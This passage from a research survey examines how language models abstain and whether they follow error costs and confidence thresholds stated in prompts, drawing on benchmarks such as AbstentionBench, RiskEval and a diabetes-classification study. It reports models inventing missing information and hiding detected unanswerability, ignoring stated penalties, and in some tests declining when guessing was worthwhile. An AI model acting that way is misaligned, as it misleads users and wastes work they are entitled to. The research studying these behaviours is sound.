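One definition of the error rate is the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, with abstentions counted as harmless. Abstaining more can only reduce this rate. But a system that answers 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong has an error rate of 10% by this definition, while people reading its answers would see an error rate of 50%.

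The other definition is selective risk, the error rate among the questions the system answers. This rate can rise when the system abstains more often. If a system answers ten questions and gets one wrong, its error rate is 10%. If it instead abstains on one of the questions it got right, the rate rises to about 11%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail by an arbitrarily large amount for losses that can rise this way.

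*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to selective risk by adding a correction for how unstable the cut-off is. The correction is larger when removing a single calibration case moves the cut-off further. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the correction was only 0.006, and it raised accuracy from just below the target to just above it. So the older method may work well enough for a classifier that ranks its answers sensibly, but developers should estimate the correction before they rely on that. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) constructs separate procedures for the two definitions and warns that a valid but badly designed procedure can still cause many unnecessary abstentions.

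### Can it certify a language model?

If a language model makes too many mistakes, no method can give it a low error rate without making it abstain often. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. If the model's error rate is μ and the target for the answers it gives is α, it must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions. This is what would happen with a perfect confidence score, which removes only wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 42 of 100 questions wrong and the target is 10%. Removing 35 wrong answers leaves 7 errors in 65, which is still slightly too many. Removing 36 leaves 6 in 64, or 9.4%.

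Kotte tested six open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on eight datasets. The tasks included finding names in text, answering questions and extracting data in a fixed format. With targets of 20% or lower, the best of three statistical methods could certify a cut-off in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. None of these 80 exceeded its target on the test data.

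The models' average error rate was 3% on extracting formatted data, where certification was easy, and 80% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With an 80% error rate, a model would have to abstain on at least 78% of questions to meet a 10% error target. Kotte notes that the tasks where users most need a guarantee are the hardest to certify. Better models reduce this problem because a lower error rate lowers the minimum abstention rate, and today's leading models are much stronger than the ones tested.

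Agreement between repeated samples was the best general-purpose confidence score. On TriviaQA, it ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time, compared with 62% for a score based on token probabilities. Certificates calibrated on one dataset usually failed on questions from another, missing the target in 14 of 16 attempts.

A guarantee about a classifier's error rate is only as reliable as the labels used to calibrate it. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines models that turn questions into database queries. The usual benchmark counts a query as correct if it returns the same table as a reference query on one database, but two queries with different meanings can return the same table by chance. Two models calibrated for a 10% risk of giving a wrong answer had actual risks of 20.0% and 17.2% when two database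 experts judged the results.

A stricter automatic test, which compares queries on several databases, only partly solved the problem. The experts considered 15% to 18% of the answers it accepted to be wrong, but only about 37% of the answers it rejected were wrong in their view. Many of the other rejections seemed to come from vague questions or faulty reference queries. Similarly, if the forum's annotators overlooked coded threats, the system could catch 90% of the threats they had labelled and still miss most of the coded ones.

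### Do language models decline unanswerable questions?

A language model can also abstain on its own by saying that it doesn't know or by asking for more information. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much medicine to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, without giving its weight. Others have false premises, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training.

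The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A smaller language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. The share ranged from almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details, to almost 100% on one set of questions with no known answer. Larger models did hardly any better. For example, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

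Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training raises accuracy. The reasoning models often invented information that was missing from the questions. Letting one of them reason longer made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

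The researchers suspect that the training rewards cause the poor abstention, and the arithmetic of error costs supports this. If a model earns a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing is never worse than abstaining. A model trained this way learns to act as if wrong answers had no penalty. In a series of models released at successive stages of training, abstention also got worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

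The models often seem to detect the problem. Their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally detect when a problem has no solution but don't report this in their answers. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model and caused few needless abstentions. This suggests that the failure is partly about when the models answer, which instructions can change, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

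These models are now several generations old, but in UtilityBench's 2026 tests, more reasoning still sharply reduced correct refusals in two of the four models it was tried on.

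## Do language models respond to error costs stated in the prompt?

Stating error costs in the prompt often changes a language model's decisions, but rarely by the right amount. Models seem to respond better to a stated threshold, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% sure", than to a penalty they have to convert into a threshold themselves.

Most of the experiments use questions that a model can either answer or decline. Answering corresponds to flagging a message on the forum, and a wrong answer corresponds to a needless flag. Manchingal and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. Under that scoring, if a wrong answer loses 1, 3 or 9 points, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%, 75% or 90%, respectively.

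### Printing the scoring rule in the question

Most benchmarks for language models give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and three colleagues proposed that test instructions state how confident a model needs to be before it answers. They thought the penalty for an error should ideally reflect its real-world harm, but considered this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

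Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, developed the idea and tested it. They call a question that states its scoring rule an "open rubric" question. The rule can take two equivalent forms. In the first, a wrong answer loses 3 points. In the second, abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer and a wrong answer earns nothing. They used the second form because it makes the threshold easy to see. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p on average and abstaining earns 0.75, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Converting penalties into thresholds is easy to get wrong. The 2025 paper paired a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, which gives 67%, and the 2026 paper uses the correct penalty of 3.

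In February 2026, they gave four leading models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question without a scoring rule and then with rules corresponding to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table shows results for the two lowest penalties. The score in the last two columns is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Correct, no rule stated | Correct, told that errors cost nothing | Score with a penalty of 1, no rule stated | Score with a penalty of 1, rule stated |
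|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 71% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 49% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 46% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored better under an error penalty of 1 when the prompt stated the penalty. Claude Opus 4.5's scores imply that it declined about a third of the questions when the prompt gave no rule. Telling it that errors carried no penalty gave it a reason to guess, and it answered 9 percentage points more of the questions correctly.

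A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, changed much more. With no scoring rule in the prompt, it declined 63% of the questions, got 16% right and got 21% wrong. When the prompt said that only correct answers counted, it declined 1.5%, got 22% right and got 77% wrong.

Getting a model to adjust its behavior by the right amount is harder. Kalai and colleagues found that the four larger models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. But all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means more than a quarter of a model's answers were wrong, although the rule was to answer only when at least 75% sure.

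A simple check outside the model's own judgement helped. The researchers had each model answer twice, asked it whether the two answers agreed, and replaced the answer with an abstention if they didn't. With a stated penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. When the prompt stated no rule and only accuracy counted, the same check lowered every model's accuracy, with Gemini's falling from 71% to 61%. Kalai and colleagues designed the experiment mainly to show how the choice of scoring affects developers' incentives, and they acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold in real prompts.

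These negative scores could result from poor calibration rather than from the models ignoring the rule. A model that assigns a 95% probability to an answer follows a 90% threshold by giving it, even if such answers are right only 60% of the time. Researchers also need the model's own probability for each answer to distinguish between these two causes.

### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected those probabilities in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* In their test, RiskEval, they told each model that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ and "ABSTAIN" earns 0, and asked it to state its confidence. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100, which moves the threshold from 9% to 99%. They tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

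The models abstained about as rarely with a penalty of 100 as with one of 0.1. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, which is appropriate because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be correct. But they should have required more confidence before answering as the penalty rose.

The researchers measured compliance as "policy consistency", the share of decisions that match the threshold rule given the model's stated confidence. They also calculated what each model would have scored if ordinary code had applied the rule to that confidence (an "external threshold"). The table shows results for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The researchers divided scores by 1 + λ, so a wrong answer subtracts almost 1 and declining every question scores 0.

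| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that followed the rule | Score when the model decided | Score when code applied the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
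| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

Using code to make the decision from each model's stated confidence raised all ten models' scores, by 0.31 to 0.69. Their stated confidence therefore contained useful information that they didn't use in their own decisions. The clearest case is GPT-5-nano, whose stated confidence on GPQA Diamond averaged 68%. With penalties of 10 and above, the threshold for answering is at least 91%, so the model should have declined nearly every question. It declined almost none, and only 0.5% of its decisions followed the rule.

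Among these six models, those that followed the rule most often had the worst scores when code applied the rule for them, probably because they were overconfident. A model that says it is 99% sure of nearly everything can answer nearly everything and still follow the rule at most penalties. Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence on this exam was off by 73 percentage points on average, so its 62% compliance rate is no evidence of good judgement. A high compliance rate is reassuring only if the model is also reasonably well calibrated.

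For the same reason, applying the rule in code can't fully fix the results. All ten models still scored below zero on Humanity's Last Exam, so declining every question would have been better. On GSM8K, code made GPT-5-nano's results slightly worse, because the model understated its confidence on easy problems and the rule made it decline questions it would have got right.

Wang and colleagues also tried a more explicit prompt, which told the models to abstain if they were not confident enough. It made almost no difference, and they conclude that the models' tendency to answer is deep-seated. But both prompts also told the models to "provide your best answer", which may have encouraged them to answer regardless of the penalty. Neither prompt stated the confidence threshold that the penalty implied.

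### Can models do the arithmetic?

To follow a stated penalty, a model has to answer the question, estimate how likely the answer is to be right, and compare the expected gain from answering with the gain from declining. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested the last skill separately.

Six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first took multiple-choice tests with four options per question and a stated scoring rule. In one version, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never help. The models still declined only 6% to 42% of the graduate-level science questions. They then faced a pure gamble with the same scores, in which they had to pick one of four boxes or decline, and they declined 93% to 99% of the time. Evidently, they could recognize a bad bet when they had no question to answer.

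The models also sometimes declined to answer when they should have guessed. When a correct answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, answering was worthwhile if the chance of being right exceeded 1/9, or about 11%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so declining was always a mistake.

One sample of a model's reasoning shows how this can happen. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, so a model that was 95% sure should have answered, with an expected gain of 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points. The model was 95% sure but declined, reasoning that the potential loss outweighed the potential gain, so it compared the sizes of the two outcomes and ignored their probabilities.

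Splitting the task into separate queries helped considerably. In prompt chaining, the model answers the question in one query, estimates its confidence in a second, and decides whether to submit the answer in a third. On the science questions with a loss of 8 for errors, GPT-4o's average score was −3.34 without scoring information, −3.21 with the scoring rule in the prompt, and −0.05 with prompt chaining. When a single prompt listed the same three steps, the score was −3.29.

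Prompt chaining lowers scores when the penalty for errors is small. When a correct answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, chaining reduced the six models' average score on the same questions from 0.41 to 0.36 (where 1 means answering everything correctly), because they declined more often. Chaining therefore made the models more cautious whether or not caution improved their scores. Even so, Wu and colleagues show that part of the failure comes from combining the skills, and a developer can avoid that part without retraining the model. *I-CALM* (2026) also studies incentives meant to make models abstain when their confidence is low, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow stated thresholds.

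### Does confidence affect the decision at all?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that a model's confidence is related to whether it answers, though RiskEval might suggest otherwise. They turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test and gave 1,000 of its questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They first measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities when it had no option to abstain, then calibrated those probabilities.

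They then added a fifth option for abstaining. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them did, and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o declined to answer 57% of the questions. Its confidence before the option was added predicted which questions it declined far better than their difficulty, wording or subject did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

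The same prompt set a different threshold for answering in each model. Abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models, and the researchers excluded a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time. Abstaining improved GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, from 64% when it had to answer every question to 69% on the questions it answered when it could abstain.

To test whether confidence causes abstention or is only correlated with it, the researchers changed Gemma's confidence directly. They averaged its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence questions, then took the difference. They added or subtracted this difference while Gemma worked on new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7% when pushed most strongly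 towards high confidence. This is good evidence that confidence drives the decision to abstain, at least in Gemma.

In the last phase, the prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently from 0 to 100, answer if the rating was above a threshold T, and otherwise abstain by choosing to ask an all-knowing model for advice. T ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Abstention rose with the threshold, which affected GPT-4o's decisions about as much as the model's confidence did.

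But GPT-4o didn't simply compare the two numbers. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a formula to its decisions, which implies that it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated threshold was about

1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

If GPT-4o had followed the instruction exactly, it would have switched from answering to abstaining when the stated threshold equaled its confidence. But at a confidence of 80%, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer when the prompt asked for only about 46% confidence. With a stated threshold of 10%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a confidence of about 60%.

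The change from answering to abstaining was also gradual. For a question on which GPT-4o was 80% confident, the fitted formula gives an abstention rate of about 24% at a stated threshold of 10%, where it should be zero, and about 80% at a stated threshold of 90%, where it should be 100%.

DeepSeek weighted its confidence and the stated threshold almost equally, as the instruction requires. Gemma responded properly only to some wordings. Given the same prompt as the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most often at a threshold of 100%. Its later results therefore show that it can follow a threshold, but they are weak evidence of how it would respond to a prompt that a developer wrote without such testing.

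### How the findings fit together

The results of Kumaran and colleagues and Wang and colleagues are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Kumaran and colleagues showed that confidence affects which questions a model declines, and Wang and colleagues showed that, in their prompt, a higher penalty didn't raise the confidence required to answer. A moderator could similarly flag the most alarming messages first and still flag the same number every day, however serious the forum's owners said a miss would be.

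The form of the rule probably matters too. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold itself, and Kalai and colleagues stated a credit for abstaining that was numerically equal to it. The models in RiskEval had to convert a penalty into a threshold while answering a very hard question, which is the combination that Wu and colleagues found difficult for models. But the form of the rule can't be the whole explanation, because Kalai and colleagues report similar results from a small trial with penalties.

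The other prompts also made abstaining more attractive. Kumaran and colleagues made it a numbered option and presented it as a way to get expert advice, whereas Wang and colleagues asked for the model's best answer. Differences like these can strongly affect GPT-5-mini. It hardly responded to penalties in RiskEval, but when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, it went from declining most SimpleQA questions to declining almost none. It also responded to a stated cost ratio in Yamin and colleagues' triage study.

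Finally, the researchers measured confidence differently. Kumaran and colleagues found that token probabilities and stated confidence were only loosely correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4), and that each independently helped predict abstention. Some decisions in RiskEval that look inconsistent with a model's stated confidence might therefore be consistent with its token probabilities, but this hardly explains why a model answers nearly every question when the penalty for a wrong answer is 100 times the reward for a correct one.

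A simple test would separate these explanations by giving one model the same questions twice, once with a penalty of 9 and once with an instruction to answer only when more than 90% sure. If the model abstained more only in the second case, the problem would be converting the penalty into a threshold. Until this is tested, a developer who knows the threshold should state it in the prompt, or preferably apply it in code as well.

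Tests on stronger models have made some of the earlier results outdated. Wu and colleagues' refusal rates describe models from 2024, and the February 2026 results from Kalai and colleagues show that not all language models abstain at the same rate regardless of the penalty. In Lei and colleagues' UtilityBench tests on still newer models, an instruction to refuse when unsure improved all four models that received it. The finding that models adjust too little to high penalties still holds, since the four models in the February test lost points with penalties of 3 and 9.

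### Unequal costs in a diabetes test

A classifier like the forum's has to choose between two errors, whereas a model that declines a question avoids one kind of error. The closest test of stated costs in yes-or-no classification is Liu and colleagues' study of 768 diabetes cases. Each prompt listed eight facts about a woman aged 21 or over, such as her age, blood glucose and body mass index, and the model rated her risk "high" or "low". The four models were Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion.

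The prompts gave eleven cost ratios, from a miss being 20 times as bad as a false alarm, through equal costs, to a false alarm being 20 times as bad as a miss. By the threshold formula, a patient should count as high risk above a probability of about 5% at one extreme and above 95% at the other. The researchers expressed the ratios in three ways that mean the same thing:

- The original wording said that the cost of a false negative was X times the cost of a false positive, and explained both terms.
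- The first paraphrase said that missing a patient who will develop diabetes was X times as costly as flagging one who will not.
- The second paraphrase said that a missed diagnosis was X-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert.

The hint to err towards "high" or "low" when uncertain appeared only with the original wording.

The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave "high" and "low" as its next word. They used the logarithm of the ratio of the two, called the log-odds, which is positive when "high" is more likely. This measure can reveal a small effect of the costs even if the final answer stays the same.

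The mirror test checks whether a larger ratio moves the log-odds in the right direction. Raising the badness of a miss from twice that of a false alarm to 20 times should increase the log-odds, and the same change with the two errors swapped should decrease them. If a model reacted only to the number 20, its log-odds would move in the same direction both times.

The coherence test checks whether the model's log-odds for each patient follow the order of the cost ratios. The researchers scored this from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (perfect), separately for the five ratios in which a miss was worse and the five in which a false alarm was worse. A coherent model should have clearly positive scores for both sets.

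Only two of the 12 combinations of four models and three wordings passed both tests. Both used the original wording with a larger model, either Llama-3.1-70B or Qwen-2.5-32B. Llama's log-odds rose by 0.71 when the cost of a miss increased and fell by 0.24 when the cost of a false alarm increased. Qwen's rose by 0.46 and fell by 0.67. In the coherence test, Llama put the ratios in broadly the right order on both sides for 78% of patients, and Qwen did so for 85%.

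Both of these models failed the mirror test with either paraphrase. With the second paraphrase, increasing the cost of a miss made Llama-3.1-70B less likely to answer "high", when it should have made that answer more likely. In eight of the ten failures, the response depended mostly on the size of the number and hardly on which error it described. The exact count depends somewhat on which ratios are compared. When the researchers compared ratios of 10 and 2 instead of 20 and 2, Llama-3.1-70B moved in opposite directions with both paraphrases.

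Even the two combinations that passed may have responded too weakly. If r is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, the threshold rule says to answer "high" when

log-odds of diabetes + ln(r) ≥ 0.

Raising r from 2 to 20 adds ln(10), or about 2.3, to the left-hand side, but the largest change among the passing combinations was 0.71. This comparison is only rough, because a model's log-odds between two words may not be on the same scale as its estimate of the patient's risk. Liu and colleagues tested the direction and order of the responses but not their size.

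The 12 combinations don't include the "when uncertain" hint, so they can't show whether it would help a model pass. The hint might make the model shift in the right direction, because it names the preferred answer, but it doesn't specify how far to shift.

### What the models did without stated costs

All four models leaned towards "high" when the prompt said nothing about costs. The table shows their default operating points and how many of the three wordings passed both tests.

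| Model | Women with diabetes rated "high" | Women without diabetes rated "high" | Wordings that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98% | 72% | 0 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 51% | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95% | 62% | 1 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 53% | 1 of 3 |

These defaults might suit a cheap screening test where a false alarm means only another blood test, but they would be a poor choice for a clinic that can't follow up on more than half of its healthy patients. A clinic that switched from Llama-3.1-70B to Qwen-2.5-32B would catch slightly more cases and flag 9 more of every 100 healthy women, without anyone deciding this was a good trade.

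Telling the models that the two errors were equally costly moved all four towards "low". The typical change in Llama-3.1-70B's log-odds was −1.125, which cuts the odds of "high" by about two-thirds. This was a larger change than the one from raising the cost of a miss from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm. The model may treat misses as worse by default, in which case stating equal costs corrects this. Alternatively, any mention of false alarms may make the model less likely to raise one, an explanation made plausible by the failures on the mirror test. Either way, a developer who adds a cost ratio to a prompt should compare the results with those from both the original prompt and one that states equal costs.

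### Where the costs get lost

Liu and colleagues also looked for the costs in the models' internal activations. They used linear probes, which check whether a simple calculation can recover information from those activations. For example, they averaged the activations for prompts in which a miss was worse, did the same for prompts in which a false alarm was worse, and checked which average the activations for a new case were closer to.

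The probes could rank patients by their actual risk about as well as standard statistical models trained on the same dataset. They could also identify which error the prompt had described as worse, and in Llama-3.1-70B they did this perfectly through the first 30 layers (the successive stages of its calculation). Perfect scores in the earliest layers mean little, since the two kinds of prompt contain different words. The results around the layer where the model's decision formed are more informative, because the probes could still read both the patient's risk and which error was worse.

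The two larger models seemed to make some use of the costs. Switching the prompt from one extreme cost ratio to the other tended to change the log-odds most for patients where the model's activations also moved most in the direction associated with costs. This correlation reached 0.73 in Qwen-2.5-32B and 0.66 in Llama-3.1-70B, but it was moderately negative in the two smaller models.

When the stated ratio rose from 2 to 20, Llama-3.1-70B's activations changed in much the same way whichever error the number applied to, with 68% to 94% of the change common to both cases. The activations seem to encode that the number was large but only weakly encode which error it applied to, which would explain why so many wordings failed the mirror test.

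This account is still tentative. A probe can find information that the model never uses. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model used its confidence by altering the activations and checking whether its decisions changed. Liu and colleagues didn't run such a test, and they read the activations only at the end of the prompt.

The models were small by current standards and had to answer in one word, so they couldn't work out a threshold first. A model that reasons before answering could calculate the threshold from the stated ratio and compare it with its estimate. GPT-5-mini's improvement in emergency triage suggests that newer models can use a stated ratio, but that result covers only the side of the mirror test where misses cost more.

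## How can one test whether a model follows its declared rule?

A tester has to compare each decision with the model's own probability for that case, because the total number of cautious decisions can look right even when many individual decisions are wrong. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so a good test combines the model's stated probability with checks that don't depend on what the model states.

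### Why counting flags is not enough

Suppose the forum's owners tell a model to assign a cost of 20 to a needless flag and 80 to a miss. The model should then flag any message it considers at least 20% likely to be a threat. The table shows what it does with six messages.

| Model's probability of a threat | Expected cost of flagging | Expected cost of letting through | What the rule requires | What the model does |
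|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 4 | Let through | Lets through |
| 10% | 18 | 8 | Let through | Lets through |
| 15% | 17 | 12 | Let through | Flags |
| 25% | 15 | 20 | Flag | Flags |
| 30% | 14 | 24 | Flag | Lets through |
| 60% | 8 | 48 | Flag | Flags |

The model breaks the rule in two of its six decisions, flagging the message at 15% and letting through the one at 30%. These errors go in opposite directions, so the model still makes three flags, as the rule requires, and counting flags would not reveal the errors. The model's decisions have a total expected cost of 76, compared with 61 for the decisions the rule requires.

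The extra expected cost of a wrong decision is (c_FP + c_FN) × |p − p*|, which is 5 for the message at 15% and 10 for the one at 30%. Mistakes near the threshold therefore matter less than those far from it.

A different threshold can't explain these decisions either, since any threshold low enough to flag the message at 15% would also flag the one at 30%. If the model had flagged everything at 15% or above, it would have made only one error, and the owners could probably have corrected that error by adjusting the costs in the prompt.

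### A high abstention rate without compliance

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this distinction on models that could answer a question or abstain. The prompts used the rule from Kalai and colleagues' open-rubric questions, under which a model should abstain if its chance of being correct is below a threshold. Moon defines compliance as answering exactly when the model's own probability of being correct exceeds the threshold.

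Following the declared rule can improve a model's score only if the model is able to abstain, has a usable estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, and compares that estimate with the threshold. Telling a model how to abstain meets only the first condition, but it can raise the abstention rate by itself.

Moon tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The main test had 1,000 short questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, whose subjects range from obscure to famous. On 500 of them, Moon varied the threshold and added or left out a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the final version of each model abstained, and includes two larger models from other families.

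| Model | No line, 50% threshold | No line, 75% | No line, 90% | With line, 50% threshold | With line, 75% | With line, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 | 5% | 6% | 5% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| SmolLM3 | 12% | 10% | 8% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
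| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised the checkpoints' average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should increase abstention, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Even when the prompt contained no rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

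A model that already abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more, but that can't fully explain the small changes. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room, and their abstention rates still changed by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

Changing the wording had more effect than changing the threshold. At the 75% threshold, the abstention rate was 24% when the prompt described the rule as point penalties, 35% and 10% with two paraphrases, and 9% when the prompt asked for a short reply. It was 55% when the prompt gave no threshold and only told the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know. The three highest rates came from the wordings that mentioned "I don't know" as a reply, which again suggests that the models reacted mainly to being offered that option.

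### Looking for reversals

If a model follows its declared rule and its beliefs stay fixed, it can't decline a question at a 50% threshold and then answer it at 90%. Moon looked for such reversals across five thresholds from 50% to 99%, without the extra line. They occurred on 13.5% of questions on average, ranging from 1.4% for one OLMo 2 checkpoint to 40.1% for the final version of OLMo 3.

Reversals can have other causes. Moon notes that stating a threshold might change a model's confidence, and that some decisions may be noisy.

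A low reversal rate is also weak evidence that a model follows its rule, because a model that always does the same thing never reverses. The OLMo 2 checkpoint with the fewest reversals answered 97% of the main test questions at the 75% threshold. With the "I abstain" line, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions, mostly because the models now declined to answer nearly every question. Such a model could still be following the rule if it estimated that almost all its answers were less than 50% likely to be right, but those estimates would have been too low. After Moon recalibrated the checkpoints' own assessments against the correct answers, applying a 50% threshold meant answering 46% of the questions on average, and 71% of those answers were correct.

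On the forum, a tester could keep the cost of a needless flag at 20 and raise the cost of a miss from 20 to 80 to 180. The threshold would fall from 50% to 20% to 10%, so every message the model flagged at the first setting should stay flagged at the other two. This test would not require asking the model for a probability.

### Giving the model the probability

A model may break its rule because it estimates the probability poorly or because it fails to compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon tried to test the comparison alone by supplying the probability. The prompt showed a question and the model's earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct (80%, for example), gave the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The stated probability took seven values from 20% to 95%.

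A model that follows its declared rule gives the answer at a stated probability of 60%, 70%, 80% or 85% when the threshold is 50%, and withholds it when the threshold is 90%. Changing the threshold makes no difference at 20% or 40%, where the model always withholds the answer, or at 95%, where it always gives it. Moon measured how much the higher threshold reduced the chance of answering at the first four probabilities, then subtracted the reduction at the other three. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one whose answers don't depend on the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

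A model that responds gradually also gets a low score, so Moon estimated the stated probability at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain. For the final version of OLMo 3, this probability was 55% with a threshold of 50%, 64% with a threshold of 75%, and 68% with a threshold of 90%. It rose with the threshold, but only about a third as much as it should have. For Tulu 3, it fell from 11% to 5% as the threshold increased.

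The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints gave roughly as much weight to their own assessment of the answer as to the probability stated in the prompt, so their failures may not mean that they can't apply a threshold. When Moon removed the question and answer, leaving only the numbers, the Tulu 3 checkpoints' scores rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. Wu and colleagues had similarly found that models handled a pure gamble better than a real question with the same scoring.

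Success on the probe is also weak evidence that a model follows its rule in normal use. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, but both hardly changed how often they abstained when the threshold applied to their own answers.

Giving a model a probability may also change how it weighs the errors. In the medical study that inferred costs from decisions, Yamin and colleagues predicted how much accurate probabilities would improve each model's decisions. When they assumed that the model's inferred costs would stay the same, their predictions had a slightly negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 when they used costs inferred from the decisions the model made after seeing the probabilities.

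The supplied numbers also made the models more consistent. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the inferred costs accounted for 75% of ordinary decisions, but for every decision when the prompt included the model's own earlier estimate. A tester who used only this kind of probe could therefore overestimate how consistent a model normally is.

### Does the model decline the right cases?

A model that declines 100 questions should decline the 100 it is most likely to get wrong. To test this, Moon compared each checkpoint with a rule that declined the same number of questions, so that neither could look more accurate just by answering fewer. The rule declined the questions with the lowest P(True) scores. To get each score, Moon showed the model its own answer in a new conversation, asked whether the answer was correct, and read the probability it assigned to the token "True".

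On average, the checkpoints declined about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than this rule did. This is weak evidence that they ignored some of what they knew, because the difference ranged from 29 fewer correct answers to 19 more, depending on the checkpoint. The average also fell to about 1 when Moon counted only questions on which the model's answer stayed the same after the prompt changed. With a score based on asking the model beforehand whether it knew the answer, the checkpoints did slightly better than the rule, though the difference could have been chance.

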